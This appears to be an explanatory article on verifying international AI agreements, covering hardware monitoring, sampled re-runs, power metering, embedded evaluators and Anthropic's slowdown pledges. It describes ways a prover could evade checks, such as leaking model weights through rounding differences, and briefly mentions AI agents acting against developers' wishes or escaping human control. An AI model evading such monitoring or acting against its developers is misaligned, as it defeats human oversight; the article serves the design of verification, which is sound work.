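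Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes, and a glass splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends out, so the prover can confirm that only correct hashes leave. The splitter can be just two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. When the device needs random numbers, both sides help generate them using sealed commitments, as in the draw for the inspection date. The Princeton physicists counted bubbles instead of relying on electronics for much the same reason.

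The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Similar components already work in financial and military networks. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. It should also fit existing data centres and take weeks or months to install.

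### Re-running a sample of the work

Computers round numbers, and the order of the steps affects the rounding, so the same calculation can give slightly different answers. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, a dishonest prover could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way. That is fast enough to copy out a large AI model in less than three days, so they consider it the most serious remaining weakness of the device.

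The solution is to make the match exact. In another paper that MIRI summarizes, Cankaya shows that most of the variation in a model's answers comes from how the developer has set up its hardware and software. If the developer records those details, an auditor can reproduce the answers exactly, even on different hardware.

That result applies to running a finished model. To make training checkable, a developer could seal a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the verifier could re-run a few of the stretches of training between copies. Re-running 1% of the training takes about 1% as much compute as the original run, whereas a cryptographic proof of the whole run would take far more compute than the run itself. But someone could design code and data to pass such a partial check, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists recognizing them as an open problem.

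Like the information barriers in warhead inspection, the sealed room has to satisfy both sides. Cankaya would put two sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each side. Both sets would receive the same data, and the room would release an answer only if they agreed. The verifier's computers could still leak a single yes-or-no answer by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate. The computers also have to run large AI models, which makes them much harder to secure than the devices on the cables.

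If a re-run doesn't match the record, the prover may have cheated, or a chip or the software may have failed. Cankaya warns that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. But if the prover can blame every violation on a fault, the checks won't deter cheating. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, which Cankaya doesn't specify.

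Re-running declared work doesn't show what else the chips were doing. A power meter can help, because extra work uses extra electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone leave a margin within which undeclared work could go undetected, because the verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work needed. The verifier can narrow this margin by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used.

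Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports an accuracy of 95%, but nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who is trying to disguise the work. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training, software that was 95% accurate on both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so about five in six alarms would be false.

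### Trusting the chip itself

A trusted execution environment would make much of this unnecessary, because the chip could sign a statement of what it had run. Cloud companies already sell the technology to customers who want to hide their data from the provider. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), Microsoft offers a version for AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar services.

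These customers trust the company that designed the chip, which rival states would find much harder. If an American company designed a chip and a Chinese company operated it, China would have to trust that the designer had left no hidden access for the US government, and the United States would have to trust that nobody in China had tampered with it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They also don't usually suit the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory.

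A chip could instead carry a built-in meter that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | What it can show | What the verifier may learn | What both sides must trust | Readiness |
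|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site visits | How many chips are at known sites | The state's computing capacity and how it organizes its sites | Factory records and the inspectors | Mostly existing methods |
| Recorded traffic | That what left the site matches the declared work | Very little beyond the hashes | The glass splitters and the guards | Designed but untested |
| Re-running samples | That the sampled work was what the prover said | The agreed answer, plus a little from each fault | The sealed room | Prototypes for running models, open problems for training |
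| Trusted execution environments | Which program a chip ran | Only what the chip signs, if it is secure | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but not secure enough for rival states |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining technical checks with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. It predicts that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers improve them much further, but that the checks that rely on people could start fairly soon. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. However, the checks in the middle two rows of the table apply only to known sites, so adding more of them doesn't help catch violations at a hidden one. Whistleblowers and spies can help with every part of the problem, including hidden sites.

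### Why research is harder to check

A fixed limit on computation becomes less strict as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach a level of performance within the limit that would have required eight times as much computation two years earlier. MIRI and others therefore want to restrict some AI research as well.

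Scher explains that this would be much harder to check because many new techniques take few chips to develop. About half of those behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s (or about 10²¹ operations). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, and 10²¹ operations is a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the leading models will probably need more chips at some point.

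Researchers are easier to monitor than experiments. Scher estimates that monitoring would need to cover only thousands or tens of thousands of them. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are easy to copy and hard to find, though monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Scher lists 28 possible measures and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and report only possible violations. Inspectors could also work there full time, as they have at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Another option is to look for the results of forbidden research by testing new models for improvements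 that nothing declared can explain.

The trade-off between transparency and security is more severe for research than for training. An inspector can count chips without knowing what they compute, but someone has to understand an experiment to judge whether it breaks a research rule. That could reveal new training methods, which RAND ranks among the most strategically valuable secrets in AI.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

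Daley argues that limits on data sharing can lead to demands for more access. If a state limits the data it shares because it fears what a rival might infer from them, the rival becomes less sure that the state is complying and analyses the data with better tools. Those tools may detect more violations, but they may also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The state then assumes the worst about any data it might share, while the rival asks for more. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which would require still more access.

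Under Coe and Vaynman's model, a better tool for analysing the inspectors' data could end a deal by making conflict attractive enough to the monitoring state. No improvement in detection would then save the deal.

The history of satellites suggests a limit to Daley's argument. Better satellites probably helped the superpowers reach SALT I, and the Soviet Union could not respond by withholding data. Daley's loop should therefore be strongest for evidence that the prover has to hand over, such as chip inventories or power readings, and weaker for hashes, which better tools can't easily turn back into data. If tools can infer a laboratory's schedule from public information, the laboratory also has less to hide and so less reason to keep inspectors out.

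Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the system should separate the relevant fact from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's glass splitters would do this for one channel. Daley also cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks. He regards it as only a demonstration of a method, since it doesn't show that a whole treaty could be verified without revealing secrets to a hostile state. The method also can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

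Daley wants the two sides to test such systems together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for such a long process, so he proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

### Evaluators inside the companies

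While engineers work on these designs, AI companies have started to let outside evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access much like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove confidential information. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

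OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay matters if others need the report in time to respond.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the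 work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

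The arrangement resembles an information barrier with people in place of the machine. METR saw the secrets and published a conclusion, and readers have to trust METR for much of how it got from one to the other. Unlike a machine that only shows a green light, METR may say whether the company removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table describing the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

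METR has also used its right to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a finding that a company with a veto might have kept out.

Redaction had mattered much less a few months before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That study examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The autumn study examined how fast research was going and why, and the best evidence about that is also useful to a competitor. This supports Scher's view that research is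 especially hard to check, though one company's redactions can't show how much it needed to withhold.

### What could an outsider check about a slowdown?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was taking several steps to slow down. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research to make AI more powerful). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

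Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that people were discussing how to verify promises about AI development before the science could support it. Companies rarely make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Her objection applies less to promises about dates, because an evaluator can check when a training run began without knowing how dangerous the model will be.

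The table shows what different observers could learn about the three pledges. The third column assumes that Anthropic lets its embedded evaluators look at the relevant records.

| Pledge | What the public can see | What an embedded evaluator could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general release until the filters improve | Whether a new model is available | How the filters perform in tests | Whether they have improved enough |
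| No main training run before January | Very little | Schedules and records of chip use | Whether a large experiment counts as part of the run |
| A 14-day wait before capabilities research | Very little | Which staff used the model, when and for what | When the 14 days begin, and what counts as capabilities research |

The start date is easier to check than the delay. A six-week delay means that training would otherwise have begun six weeks earlier, and only internal plans can support that claim. If Anthropic sealed its planned dates before deciding on a delay, it could later prove what it had planned, but not that it would have kept to the plan. Outsiders could infer little about the start date from power readings, because smaller-scale research continues and the chips also serve customers.

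The 14-day wait depends mainly on how staff use a model inside the company. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that can link an answer to the model that produced it. This could help show which model staff had used, but not whether they were doing capabilities research. To check that, an evaluator would have to read some of their requests, which could reveal the company's research plans.

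Breaking the training pledge in secret might gain Anthropic very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. By the deterrence formula, a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain is this small. A longer pause that depended on rivals pausing too would make cheating much more tempting. METR now has people at Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, so it might be able to tell each company whether the other had started a large training run. Both companies would have to let METR check for this and promise not to redact its answer.
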